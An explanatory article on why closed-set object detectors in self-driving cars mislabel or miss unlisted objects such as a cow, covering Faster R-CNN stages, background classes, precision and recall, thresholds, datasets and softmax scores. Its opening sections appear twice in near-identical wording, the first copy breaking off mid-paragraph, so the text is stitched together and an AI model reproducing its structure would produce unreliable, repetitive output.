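# Why object detectors with a fixed list of classes mislabel or miss unfamiliar objects on the road

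## How a detector with a fixed class list works

An object detector is a program that takes in a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with the name of an object and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose a car on a rural road has a detector with four classes (car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist), and a cow is standing in the lane ahead. The detector cannot report a cow because "cow" is not one of its classes. It will probably either mislabel the animal, for example by putting a box round it with the name "pedestrian" and a score of 0.7, or miss it and output nothing at that spot. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) class both errors as safety-critical in *FindMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for such cases.

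A detector like this one is closed-set, meaning that its developers fix the list of classes before training and it can only output a class on that list or nothing. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes this as the most prevalent approach in autonomous vehicles. Detectors that work on point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, return three-dimensional boxes, but they usually label them from a fixed list too.

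### From the image to the boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes every stage of the detector of that name, and researchers who study unfamiliar objects still test it, so it is a convenient example. In this example, the picture shows a cow and, further away, an oncoming car.

The network first converts the picture into a coarse grid of numerical features. At each grid position it places nine template boxes, called anchors, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a grid of about 60 by 40, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate regions. For each candidate, the network computes a correction to the box's position and size, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains an object. Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership of a set of object classes, as opposed to background. The network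 learns it from labelled examples, so the score depends on which objects people have labelled.

Many candidates cover the same thing, so the detector needs a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. When two candidates have an IoU above 0.7, Faster R-CNN keeps the one with the higher objectness score. This leaves about 2,000 regions, of which at most the 300 highest-scoring go on to the second stage.

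Girshick had already designed that second stage in *Fast R-CNN* (2015). For each region, it computes one score per class and one for a catch-all background class, and the scores add up to 1. It also computes a separate refined box for each class. With four classes, every region gets five scores. The oncoming car might score 0.93 for car, 0.03 for truck, 0.03 for background and close to 0 for the other two classes. The cow's region is scored for the same four classes and background, with no separate score for any other kind of object.

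The detector then discards every box whose class score falls below a set threshold, testing each class score separately. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that these detectors do not check whether background scored higher, because background tends to outscore the correct class even when the object is a listed one. So if the threshold is 0.3, a region that scores 0.60 for background and 0.35 for pedestrian is reported as a pedestrian.

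The remaining boxes usually include several for each object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The detector keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes any other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats the process with the boxes that are left. In Girshick's design this happens separately for each class, so the cow could in principle end up with two boxes, one marked "pedestrian" and one marked "cyclist". Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 (2026), skip non-maximum suppression and output one box per object directly. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the later model, cites the developer's figure of a 43% gain in speed on ordinary processors.

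Not every design has a background class. RetinaNet, as Dhamija and colleagues describe it, computes an independent yes-or-no score for each class, and a region with no listed object should score low on all of them. The early YOLO detectors use a separate objectness score alongside the class scores. These differences affect how often a detector makes each error, but none of these designs has an output for an object that is clearly present but not on the list.

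### Training and the background class

A closed-set detector learns from images in which annotators have drawn a box around each object of a listed class and labeled it with that class. The PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which Ren and colleagues used, has 20 classes and about 5,000 training images. Training runs the network on such images and adjusts its weights so that its boxes and class scores better match the annotators' boxes and labels.

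IoU determines the training label for each region. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a candidate with an IoU above 0.7 with some labelled box counts as an object, and one below 0.3 with every labelled box counts as a non-object. Candidates in between normally have no effect, so the shifted box in the example above, at 0.67, would not affect the first stage's training. The second stage uses a lower threshold, and a region takes the class of a labelled object if their IoU is at least 0.5. Girshick draws the background examples from regions whose highest IoU with any labelled box is between 0.1 and 0.5.

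The penalty for each region is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Background can also be the right class, and it often is. Of the 128 regions that Girshick uses in each training step, 32 show listed objects and 96 show background.

Most of a road picture is tarmac, hedge and sky. A background class lets the classifier label those patches as none of the listed objects. Without one, it has to give every patch a listed name. Dhamija and colleagues write that early detectors without a background class produced many false detections, and that developers no longer use them.

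Its intended job is wider than that, however. Developers also rely on it to reject every object that is not on the list, and here the training data cannot do what they need. The list is short and the set of other things in the world has no end, so a training set can hold only a small sample of them. Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject kinds of object that were absent from its training. (Some unlisted objects are present in the training pictures, without a label, and can end up among the background examples.)

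### Accuracy figures and the choice of threshold

Developers judge a detector on test pictures that annotators have labelled in the same way. A box commonly counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled object. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Suppose that the test pictures contain four cars and that the detector produces five "car" boxes, with scores of 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (wrong). The threshold then decides both figures:

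| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. In this example, each of the four cars contributes up to a quarter of the score. Precision is 1.00 when the detector finds the first car, 1.00 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth car, which adds nothing, so the average precision is 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP), the figure most papers report, is the average over all classes.

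The cow has little effect on this score. Recall covers only objects in the listed classes, so missing a cow in a test picture does not lower it. Reporting the cow as a pedestrian lowers precision slightly, but the score does not separate that error from boxes drawn around background texture, which is one of Dhamija and colleagues' complaints about standard tests.

The developer has to choose the threshold at which a vehicle's detector runs. Montoya and colleagues describe the usual choice as the value that maximises mAP on test data for the listed classes. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposed a different accuracy measure, found that the best thresholds clustered around 0.3 for one detector, SSD-512, and around 0.7 for another, Faster R-CNN, with wide differences between classes. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which detector and class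 it came from.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) treats the threshold as a trade-off, which I think is the clearest way to explain it.

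## How a detector with a fixed class list works

An object detector is a program that takes in a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with an object name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose a car on a rural road has a detector with four classes (car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist), and a cow is standing in the lane ahead. The detector cannot report a cow because "cow" is not one of its classes. It will probably either mislabel the cow, for example by putting a box around it and naming it "pedestrian" with a score of 0.7, or miss it and output nothing at that spot. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) class both errors as safety-critical in *FindMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for such cases.

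A detector is closed-set if its developers fix the list of classes before training. It can only label an object with a class on that list or leave the object undetected. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes this as the most prevalent approach in autonomous vehicles. Some detectors work on point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and return three-dimensional boxes. They usually label these boxes from a fixed list too.

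### From the image to the boxes

Faster R-CNN is a convenient example because Ren, He and colleagues (2015) describe every stage of the detector in the paper of the same name, and researchers who study unfamiliar objects still test it. Suppose the picture shows the cow and, further away, an oncoming car.

The network first converts the picture into a coarse grid of numerical features. At each grid position it places nine template boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels gives a grid of about 60 by 40, and so roughly 20,000 candidate regions. For each candidate, the network computes a correction to the box's position and size, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains an object. But Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership of a set of object classes, as opposed to background, and the network learns it from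 objects that people have labelled.

Many candidates cover the same thing, so the detector measures how much they overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. When two candidates have an IoU above 0.7, Faster R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher objectness score. About 2,000 regions remain, and the detector passes the highest-scoring ones, at most 300, to the second stage.

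Girshick (2015) had already designed that second stage in *Fast R-CNN*. For each region, it computes one score per class, plus one for a catch-all background class, and the scores add up to 1. It also computes a separate refined box for each class. With four classes, every region gets five scores. The oncoming car might get 0.93 for car, 0.03 for truck, 0.03 for background and close to zero for the other two classes. The cow's region is also scored for only those four classes and background, so it gets no score for any other kind of object.

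The detector then discards every box whose class score falls below a set threshold, testing each class score separately. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues) points out that these detectors do not check whether background scored higher, because background tends to outscore the correct class even when the object belongs to a listed class. With a threshold of 0.3, a region that scores 0.60 for background and 0.35 for pedestrian is therefore labeled a pedestrian.

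The remaining boxes usually include several for each object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The detector keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes any other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats the process with the boxes that are left. In Girshick's design this happens separately for each class, so the cow could in principle end up with two boxes, one marked "pedestrian" and one marked "cyclist". Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 (2026), skip non-maximum suppression and output one box per object directly. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the later model, cites its developer's figure of a 43% speed gain on ordinary processors.

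Some designs have no background class. Dhamija and colleagues describe RetinaNet as computing an independent yes-or-no score for each class, so a region with no listed object should score low on all of them. The early YOLO detectors pair an objectness score with the class scores. These designs respond differently to unfamiliar objects, but none has an output for an object that is clearly present but not on the list.

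### Training and the background class

A closed-set detector learns from pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each object of a listed class and labeled it with that class. The PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, which Ren and colleagues used, has 20 classes and about 5,000 training pictures. Training runs the network on such pictures and adjusts its weights so that its class scores and boxes more closely match the annotators' labels and boxes.

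IoU determines the correct label for each region. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, a candidate with an IoU above 0.7 with some labelled box counts as an object, and one below 0.3 with every labelled box counts as a non-object. Candidates in between, such as one as far off as the shifted box above (0.67), normally have no effect. The second stage is more lenient, and a region takes the class of a labelled object if their IoU is at least 0.5. Girshick draws the background examples from regions whose highest IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5.

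The classification penalty for each region is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Background also counts as a class, and it is the correct one for 96 of the 128 regions that Girshick uses in each training step. The other 32 show listed objects.

The background class is for patches of the picture that contain no listed object. Most of a road picture is tarmac, hedge and sky, and a classifier without a background class has to give every patch one of the listed names. Dhamija and colleagues write that early detectors without this class produced many false detections, and that developers have since abandoned them.

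Its intended job is wider than that, however. Developers also rely on it to reject every object that is not on the list, and here the training data cannot do what they need. The list is short and the set of other things in the world has no end, so a training set can hold only a small sample of them. Dhamija and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject kinds of object that were absent from its training. (Some unlisted objects are present in the training pictures, without a label, and can end up among the background examples.)

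### Accuracy figures and the choice of threshold

Developers judge a detector on test pictures that annotators have labelled in the same way. A box commonly counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled object. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Suppose that the test pictures contain four cars and that the detector produces five "car" boxes, with scores of 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (wrong). The threshold then decides both figures:

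| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall. In this example, each of the four cars counts for a quarter of the score. Precision is 1.00 when the detector finds the first car, 1.00 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth car, which adds nothing, so the average precision is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Papers on detection routinely report mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision averaged over all classes.

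The cow has little effect on this score. It belongs to no listed class, so it doesn't count toward recall, and a detector that misses a cow in a test picture loses nothing. A detector that reports the cow as a pedestrian loses a little precision, but the score doesn't distinguish that error from a box around random background texture. This is one of Dhamija and colleagues' complaints about standard tests.

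The developer has to choose the threshold a vehicle's detector runs at. Montoya and colleagues say developers usually choose the value that maximises mAP on test data for the listed classes. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposed a different accuracy measure, found that the best thresholds clustered around 0.3 for one detector, SSD-512, and around 0.7 for another, Faster R-CNN, and varied widely between classes. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which detector and class it came from.

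Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, treat the threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and missed objects. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a developer will accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a given box is real. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping the box and λp for discarding it, so the developer should keep it when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore 0.5 for a developer who thinks the two errors equally bad (λ = 1) and 0.1 for one who would accept nine false alarms to avoid a miss (λ = 9).

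Taylor and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv8x on BDD100K, a large collection of driving pictures. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night, and reducing the misses to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture. These figures count only misses of objects on the class list. A box counts as "real" in this scheme only if it matches a labelled object, so no value of λ gives any weight to finding an unlisted object such as the cow. The vehicle's own records would not show the problem either, because a miss "leaves no trace at run time", as Taylor and colleagues put it.

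### The rest of the driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which detection is an early stage in a chain. Later stages track the objects, predict where they will go over the next several seconds, plan a path and turn that path into steering and braking. Several of these stages use the class label. For example, the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, links detections from one frame to the next and estimates each object's speed. Its limits for a match depend on the class, and it has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects. The prediction module needs the label as an input, according to Autoware's *map_based_prediction*. In the planner, the module that stops the car for obstacles considers only the object types that its settings mark for stopping. The module that steers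 round stationary objects excludes pedestrians and bicycles near a crosswalk because the car should stop for them if they are crossing, as Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* explains. Control, the last stage, is the only one that works from the planned path alone.

Driving systems rarely rely on a detector alone. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists, beside the neural detectors, a step that groups lidar points into objects without classifying them, another that marks points the car must avoid, and a grid map of free space and blind spots. Autoware's message format also includes the labels ANIMAL and UNKNOWN, but they are useful only if some detector assigns them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a module that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, a vision-language model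 that interprets unusual scenes, and a separate onboard check of every path the system proposes.

Other systems plan directly from sensor data. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to this approach in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the whole chain from camera input to the controls with a single neural network. This approach is usually called "end-to-end" driving, but the term covers a wide range of designs. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that many influential end-to-end systems keep representations of objects or of filled space inside the network. One of them, UniAD, still detects and tracks objects as intermediate steps in planning, so a system without a separate detector can still have a class list.

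## Which road objects fall outside the class list

An object is unfamiliar only in relation to a particular class list. The lists in public driving data are not much longer than the four classes in the cow example. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes ten classes for pictures from 100,000 videos that US drivers recorded. The Waymo Open Dataset has three classes of box for camera pictures and four for lidar data, according to Waymo's *Perception* page. The nuScenes dataset, from the driverless-taxi company nuTonomy (now Motional), has 23 classes, but its standard detection task uses only ten.

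| Dataset | Classes for detection | Animals | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, person, rider, traffic light, traffic sign | No class | No class |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist; in lidar data also sign | Pixel labels, no boxes | No class of that name |
| nuScenes | Car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier | Boxes, but outside the detection task | Boxes, but outside the detection task |

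BDD100K contains 1,021,857 cars but only 179 trains. Annotators also outlined objects in a smaller set of pictures, and the supplement to *BDD100K* (2020) shows 22 kinds, including banners, billboards and caravans. Animals and debris are missing from these 22 too.

Waymo provides more detailed labels for a subset of 100,000 camera images, assigning every pixel to one of 28 categories, including "Ground Animal" and "Bird". Only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are outlined individually, so the labels for a herd of cows show which pixels are animal but not where one cow ends and the next begins. These lists are also a poor guide to what Waymo's own cars recognise, since Waymo says on its *About* page that the dataset does not reflect the full capabilities of its systems.

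The nuScenes detection list leaves out animals and debris, even though the dataset's makers had labelled boxes for both. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the labelling company Scale AI annotated 23 classes in 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. For the detection task, the makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020). They merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". They removed nine classes: animals, debris, pushable or pullable objects, bicycle racks, ambulances, police vehicles, personal mobility devices, strollers and wheelchairs.

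That rule selects classes by frequency, regardless of danger. This is practical, since a detector learns little from a handful of examples. Even among the ten remaining classes, one lidar detector reached an average precision of 68.4% for cars but 4.1% for construction vehicles, which are rare and vary a lot in shape. But a detector trained only on the standard task has no class for strollers or ambulances. The missing ambulance class probably does less damage, because a detector that reports an ambulance as a truck has still found a large vehicle in the right place.

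### Known and unknown objects

How difficult an object is for a detector depends on whether it is on the class list and whether the training pictures contained anything like it. Dhamija and colleagues combine these two factors in a set of categories adapted from earlier work by Miller and colleagues. The examples here are for the detector with four classes.

| Category | Meaning | Road example |
|---|---|---|
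| Known known | A listed object that resembles the training examples | A hatchback ahead in daylight |
| Unknown known | A listed object in an unfamiliar view or condition | A truck lying on its side |
| Known unknown | Unlisted content that the detector learned to ignore in training | Hedges, roadside trees and sky |
| Unknown unknown | An unlisted object of a kind absent from training | A cow, if no training picture shows one |
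| Mixed unknown | Unlabelled content that may include both kinds of unknown | A verge with ordinary litter bins and a dumped mattress |

Dhamija and colleagues added the mixed unknowns to Miller's scheme. The original scheme works if a researcher can tell which unlisted things appeared in the training pictures, but those things have no labels. A cow could be in the corner of a few training pictures without anyone having recorded it.

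In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case, the industry's term for a rare and difficult situation, as an input that has almost zero probability under the training data. An object can therefore stop being a corner case when developers add such data, even if the object and the class list stay the same. They prefer this definition to lists of situations that people find difficult. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have sold automated driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

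Adding pictures of a new object teaches a closed-set detector to recognize the object only if the class list includes it and annotators label it in those pictures. Adding a thousand pictures with unlabelled cows would make cows a known unknown, an object the detector has learned to ignore.

### New classes, new views and poor visibility

If a car fails to detect a dog in daylight, an overturned truck and a cat in the dark, the three failures have different causes, even though they look the same from outside.

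The dog belongs to a new class, one that is not on the detector's list. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), who collected unusual road scenes in *CODA*, call such objects inherently undetectable for detectors trained on common classes. That is slightly too strong, because the detector may still detect the dog but give it the wrong label.

The overturned truck belongs to a listed class, so the detector should label it a truck. The standard tests penalise a detector that misses it, because it is a new view of that class and not, strictly speaking, an unfamiliar object. Developers can work on this failure by collecting pictures of overturned trucks, without changing the class list.

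Published definitions often don't make this difference clear. Li and colleagues mention an overturned truck together with a runaway tyre, though only the tyre lacks a class. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish "semantic" corner cases, where a new object appears in an otherwise ordinary picture, from "covariate" ones, where weather or light changes the whole picture. Their formula for a semantic case requires a label that is almost absent from the training data, while the one for a covariate case requires a whole picture unlike that data. An overturned truck in clear weather satisfies neither, since "truck" is a common label and the rest of the picture is normal. Their text counts unknown variants of known categories as semantic cases, so the semantic formula seems narrower than they intended.

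The cat in the dark is both a new class and hard to see. To find out which problem caused the miss, a developer could check whether the detector finds listed objects of similar size in the same light, and what it does with a cat by day. Darkness alone is a serious handicap. On night scenes in *nuScenes*, mean average precision was 36% lower than on the full validation set for a lidar detector, and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. All of these figures concern listed classes. (Night scenes also contain few objects, and annotators find them harder to label, so some of the drop may come from the test itself.)

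Objects in the dark remain hard to detect even when a detector has been trained on dark pictures. Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 30,000 daytime pictures. Its average precision was 30.6% on daytime test pictures and 23.6% on pictures from night, dawn and dusk. When they trained it on 30,000 of the darker pictures instead, its average precision on dark test pictures rose only to 25.3%. Night driving may therefore remain hard even after it stops being a corner case in Schmidt and colleagues' sense.

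### Objects that are difficult to classify

Most class lists cover a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but annotators label this case by different rules. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* rules, for a benchmark with 26 classes, define a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, so the person is a pedestrian and the bicycle is a separate object. Scale's labelling guide, *Private Docs Introduction*, has a class called "Pedestrian with Object", with one box around both. If the person's box is as tall as the combined box and a third as wide, their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33. A detector trained under one rule and tested under the other would then fail the usual 0.5 requirement, although either box would give the car a reason to brake.

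Whether a horse-drawn cart falls outside the class list depends partly on how broad the classes are. The nuScenes detection task has no class for the horse and no obvious one for the cart. BDD100K has annotations for "other vehicle", which might fit the cart, but its tracking-task scoring code on GitHub accepts only eight named classes and treats "other vehicle" as a distractor. Waymo's single "vehicle" class could plausibly include the cart, depending on the instructions to annotators. If it does, the cart is an unfamiliar example of a listed class rather than a new class.

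A broad class such as "vehicle" is a correct label for a horse-drawn cart, and the detector has some chance of assigning it by generalising from other vehicles. The cart is still no easier to recognise, because a network that learned "vehicle" from cars, trucks and buses was not trained on horses in harness. The broad label also gives later stages less information about the object than a specific class would. A prediction module that receives only "vehicle" may predict that the cart will accelerate like a car.

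When a tow truck carries a car, both objects are on the class list and the correct output is two boxes. Schmidt and colleagues would class the car as a known object in an unusual location, which they consider a corner case only if the model depends on location. The risk comes mostly after detection, when a planner might treat the towed car as able to brake or turn by itself.

If a detector mistakes a life-size pedestrian printed on the side of a bus for a real one, it has made a false alarm, but no unfamiliar object is involved. The bus is on the class list, and there is no real pedestrian. Adding classes would be of little use, but a lidar could show that the figure is flat against the bus.

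A plastic bag has no class in BDD100K and no box class in the Waymo data. The nuScenes annotators might have labeled a large one as debris. A bag is as far outside the class list as a fallen mattress, but most drivers would go straight over an empty bag and try hard to avoid the mattress. A developer who wants the car to respond to unlisted objects therefore needs a way to decide which ones matter.

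### Which unknown objects a detector should find

*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that "detect all unknown objects" is an ill-posed task because a detector, unlike an image classifier, must decide which parts of a picture to box. A classifier only has to name the picture, so "unknown" can mean that none of the listed names fits. Training labels specify what a detector should box for the listed classes, but nobody can specify this in advance for an unlimited set of other classes.

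Hosoya and colleagues argue that people do not agree on what an object is, which makes it hard to define the task of putting a box around every object. A car has wheels, side mirrors and headlights, and each could count as an object for some purpose. They also show pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, that contain many unlabelled things. It is unclear which of these a good detector should report.

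To calculate recall for unknown objects, a tester needs to know how many there are in each picture, which depends on what counts as an unknown object. Researchers have mostly relied on two other measures. One is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as listed classes, and the other divides that number by its detections of listed classes. Both count only wrong labels, so a detector that misses every unknown object would get a perfect score. Hosoya and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods on these measures changed with the confidence threshold.

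Their objection is much weaker for wrong labels than for missed objects. Reporting a cow as a pedestrian is an error under any definition of "object", but counting something as missed requires first deciding that the detector should have found it.

Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to unknown classes within a named super-class, a broader category that also contains the known classes. In one of their examples, a driver-assistance system recognizes the traffic signs of one region and must mark unfamiliar signs elsewhere as "unknown". It can ignore everything that is not a traffic sign. Testers can then label every sign in the test pictures and calculate average precision for the unknown ones as usual. The task should also be easier because signs tend to look alike. But the existing methods they tested in this setting did not perform well enough for practical use.

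Detecting unfamiliar objects as unknown members of a super-class works for some road objects. If the super-class is "animal" and the detector knows dogs and horses, it has a fair chance of marking a cow as an unknown animal. The method works less well for a mattress or a fallen load, which have little in common with any listed class. A developer could name the super-class "obstacle", and Hosoya and colleagues accept that the choice of super-class is arbitrary. But obstacles don't look alike, so the developer would lose the visual similarity that was supposed to make the task easier.

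For driving, another answer is that the car needs to find whatever it should not hit. Li and colleagues use a similar criterion. Their collection includes only objects that block, or are about to block, a possible path of the vehicle and that are new in class or appearance. Trees and buildings beside the road do not qualify. This approach also resolves Hosoya and colleagues' example of the wheel, which needs its own box when it is lying in the lane but not while it is attached to a car that already has a box around it.

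The reply gives the detector a purpose, but it does not settle every case. Schmidt and colleagues criticise an older definition of this kind, based on a "relevant" object in a "relevant" location, as ambiguous. Li and colleagues' criterion also concerns what the car could hit, which includes more than what it should avoid. To exclude tin cans and small branches, they removed lidar points at ground level before grouping the rest into objects, in effect using height above the road as a proxy for harm.

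A manhole cover is a good test of these proposals. A detector that reports every object might have to report it. A detector that reports only objects in the super-class "vehicle" or "animal" can ignore it. So can a detector that reports only things the car should not hit, as long as the cover lies flush with the road. If the cover has tipped up, the car should avoid it, but the super-class detector would still ignore it. If the cover is missing, the danger is a hole rather than an object, so a rule about objects fails, and the developer has to extend it to anywhere the car should not drive.

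A cardboard box is harder because whether the car should avoid it depends on what is inside, which neither a camera nor a lidar can normally see. The decision also depends on the alternatives, since braking hard for an empty box with a truck close behind could be worse than hitting it. The box falls outside the usual super-classes, so Hosoya and colleagues' remedy would leave it out unless someone had added a category such as debris. A developer could instead set the system to treat anything above a certain height as solid, and accept that it will sometimes brake for empty boxes.

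## How an unfamiliar object gets a confident wrong label

Suppose the four-class detector puts a box around the cow and labels it "cyclist" with a score of 0.67. From the label and score alone, the rest of the driving system cannot tell the cow from a real cyclist in poor light. A short calculation at the end of the network produces the score and explains much of the error.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

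For each candidate region, the last layer of a detector such as Faster R-CNN computes one raw score, or logit, per class, including background. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into confidence scores. If z is the raw score of a class, its confidence score p is

p = e^z / (sum of e^z over all classes)

where e is about 2.718. The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the confidence scores add up to 1. With invented raw scores for the cow's region, the calculation looks like this:

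| Class | Raw score z | e^z | Confidence score p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrian | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.15 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Car | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a cyclist.

Subtracting 6 from all five raw scores leaves "cyclist" with −2.5 and the other classes with even less. Each exponential shrinks by the same factor, about 403, which cancels in the division, so the cow is still labeled "cyclist" with a score of 0.67. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so a region that matches "cyclist" poorly and everything else worse can get the same confidence score as a region that matches "cyclist" well. Training does not correct this, because the penalty for a wrong answer is computed from the softmax scores and so does not depend on the overall level of the raw scores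 either.

The background class is supposed to hold down the cow's "cyclist" score, but here it only lowers it from 0.74 to 0.67. To push "cyclist" below 0.5, background would need a raw score of about 3.1, twice what it has. The network learned background from tarmac, hedges, sky and badly placed boxes around listed objects, and a cow in the middle of its box does not look much like any of these. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) notes that a single background class also requires all unknown objects to have features (the numbers from which the network computes its raw scores) in one region of the feature space. There is no obvious reason why a cow, a mattress and a loose tyre would share such a region.

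### How the cow gets through other designs

RetinaNet, which has no background class, computes its yes-or-no scores with a sigmoid instead of softmax. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a raw score z of 0 into 0.5, 3 into about 0.95, and −3 into about 0.05. The scores need not add up to 1. Dhamija and colleagues explain why with the example of a person sitting on a chair with a cat on their lap. All three can fill much the same region, so a high score for one should not force down the scores for the others.

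A sigmoid does depend on the level of the raw score. Subtracting 6 from a raw score of 3.5 lowers the confidence score from 0.97 to 0.08, so a region with weak evidence for every class should get a low confidence score for every class. But the network learned its "cyclist" score by separating cyclists from whatever else was in the training pictures. If the cow shares enough of the features that distinguish cyclists from cars, trucks and tarmac, it might get a raw "cyclist" score of 0.8 and a confidence score of 0.69, which the scores for other classes can't reduce.

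The early YOLO detectors multiply an objectness score by a class score. Their developers present objectness as the probability that a region contains one of the listed objects, so it should be low for an unlisted object such as a cow. But Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unlisted objects, and suggest reading it as a score for objects in general. The cow might then correctly get 0.9 for objectness, because it is an object, and 0.7 for "cyclist", the best fit among the listed classes. The product is 0.63, and the detector reports a cyclist.

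Transformer detectors use a fixed number of "queries", each of which can produce one box. The original, DETR, gives each query a softmax score for every listed class and for "no object". The network learns "no object" from queries that match no labelled object, so the output means "no labelled object", and a listed class can outscore it on an unlisted animal such as a cow, just as one can outscore a background class. Later versions often use a separate sigmoid score for each class instead. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) tested one of these, Deformable DETR, and counted every pair of query and class with a sigmoid score above 0.1 as a detection. Under that rule, a single query can label the cow as both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

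### Choosing a name and deciding to report it

A simple image classifier has to pick one of its classes, so it picks the nearest. A detector can also output nothing, so the common explanation that it had to pick the nearest class doesn't account for why it labeled the cow at all.

The detector must choose a name from its fixed list, and it labels the cow "cyclist" only because "cow" is not on that list. But most detectors report the box whenever a class score reaches the threshold, even if the background score is higher.

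In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) tried adding the missing comparison to Faster R-CNN, so that it discarded every region where background had the highest score. On BDD100K, precision rose from 61% to 76%, recall fell from 72% to 64%, and mean average precision fell from 26.4% to 25.2%. The discarded boxes mostly contained small, partly hidden or badly lit things, often near the edge of the picture.

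Including background in the maximum would not have stopped the detector from labeling the cow "cyclist". Softmax scores add up to 1, so background cannot beat a class that scores above 0.5, and the extra comparison matters only for boxes with lower scores. Lee and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.57 for a version trained on PASCAL VOC and 0.40 for one trained on BDD100K. At 0.57, the comparison could never change the result. The cow's score of 0.67 is above both thresholds.

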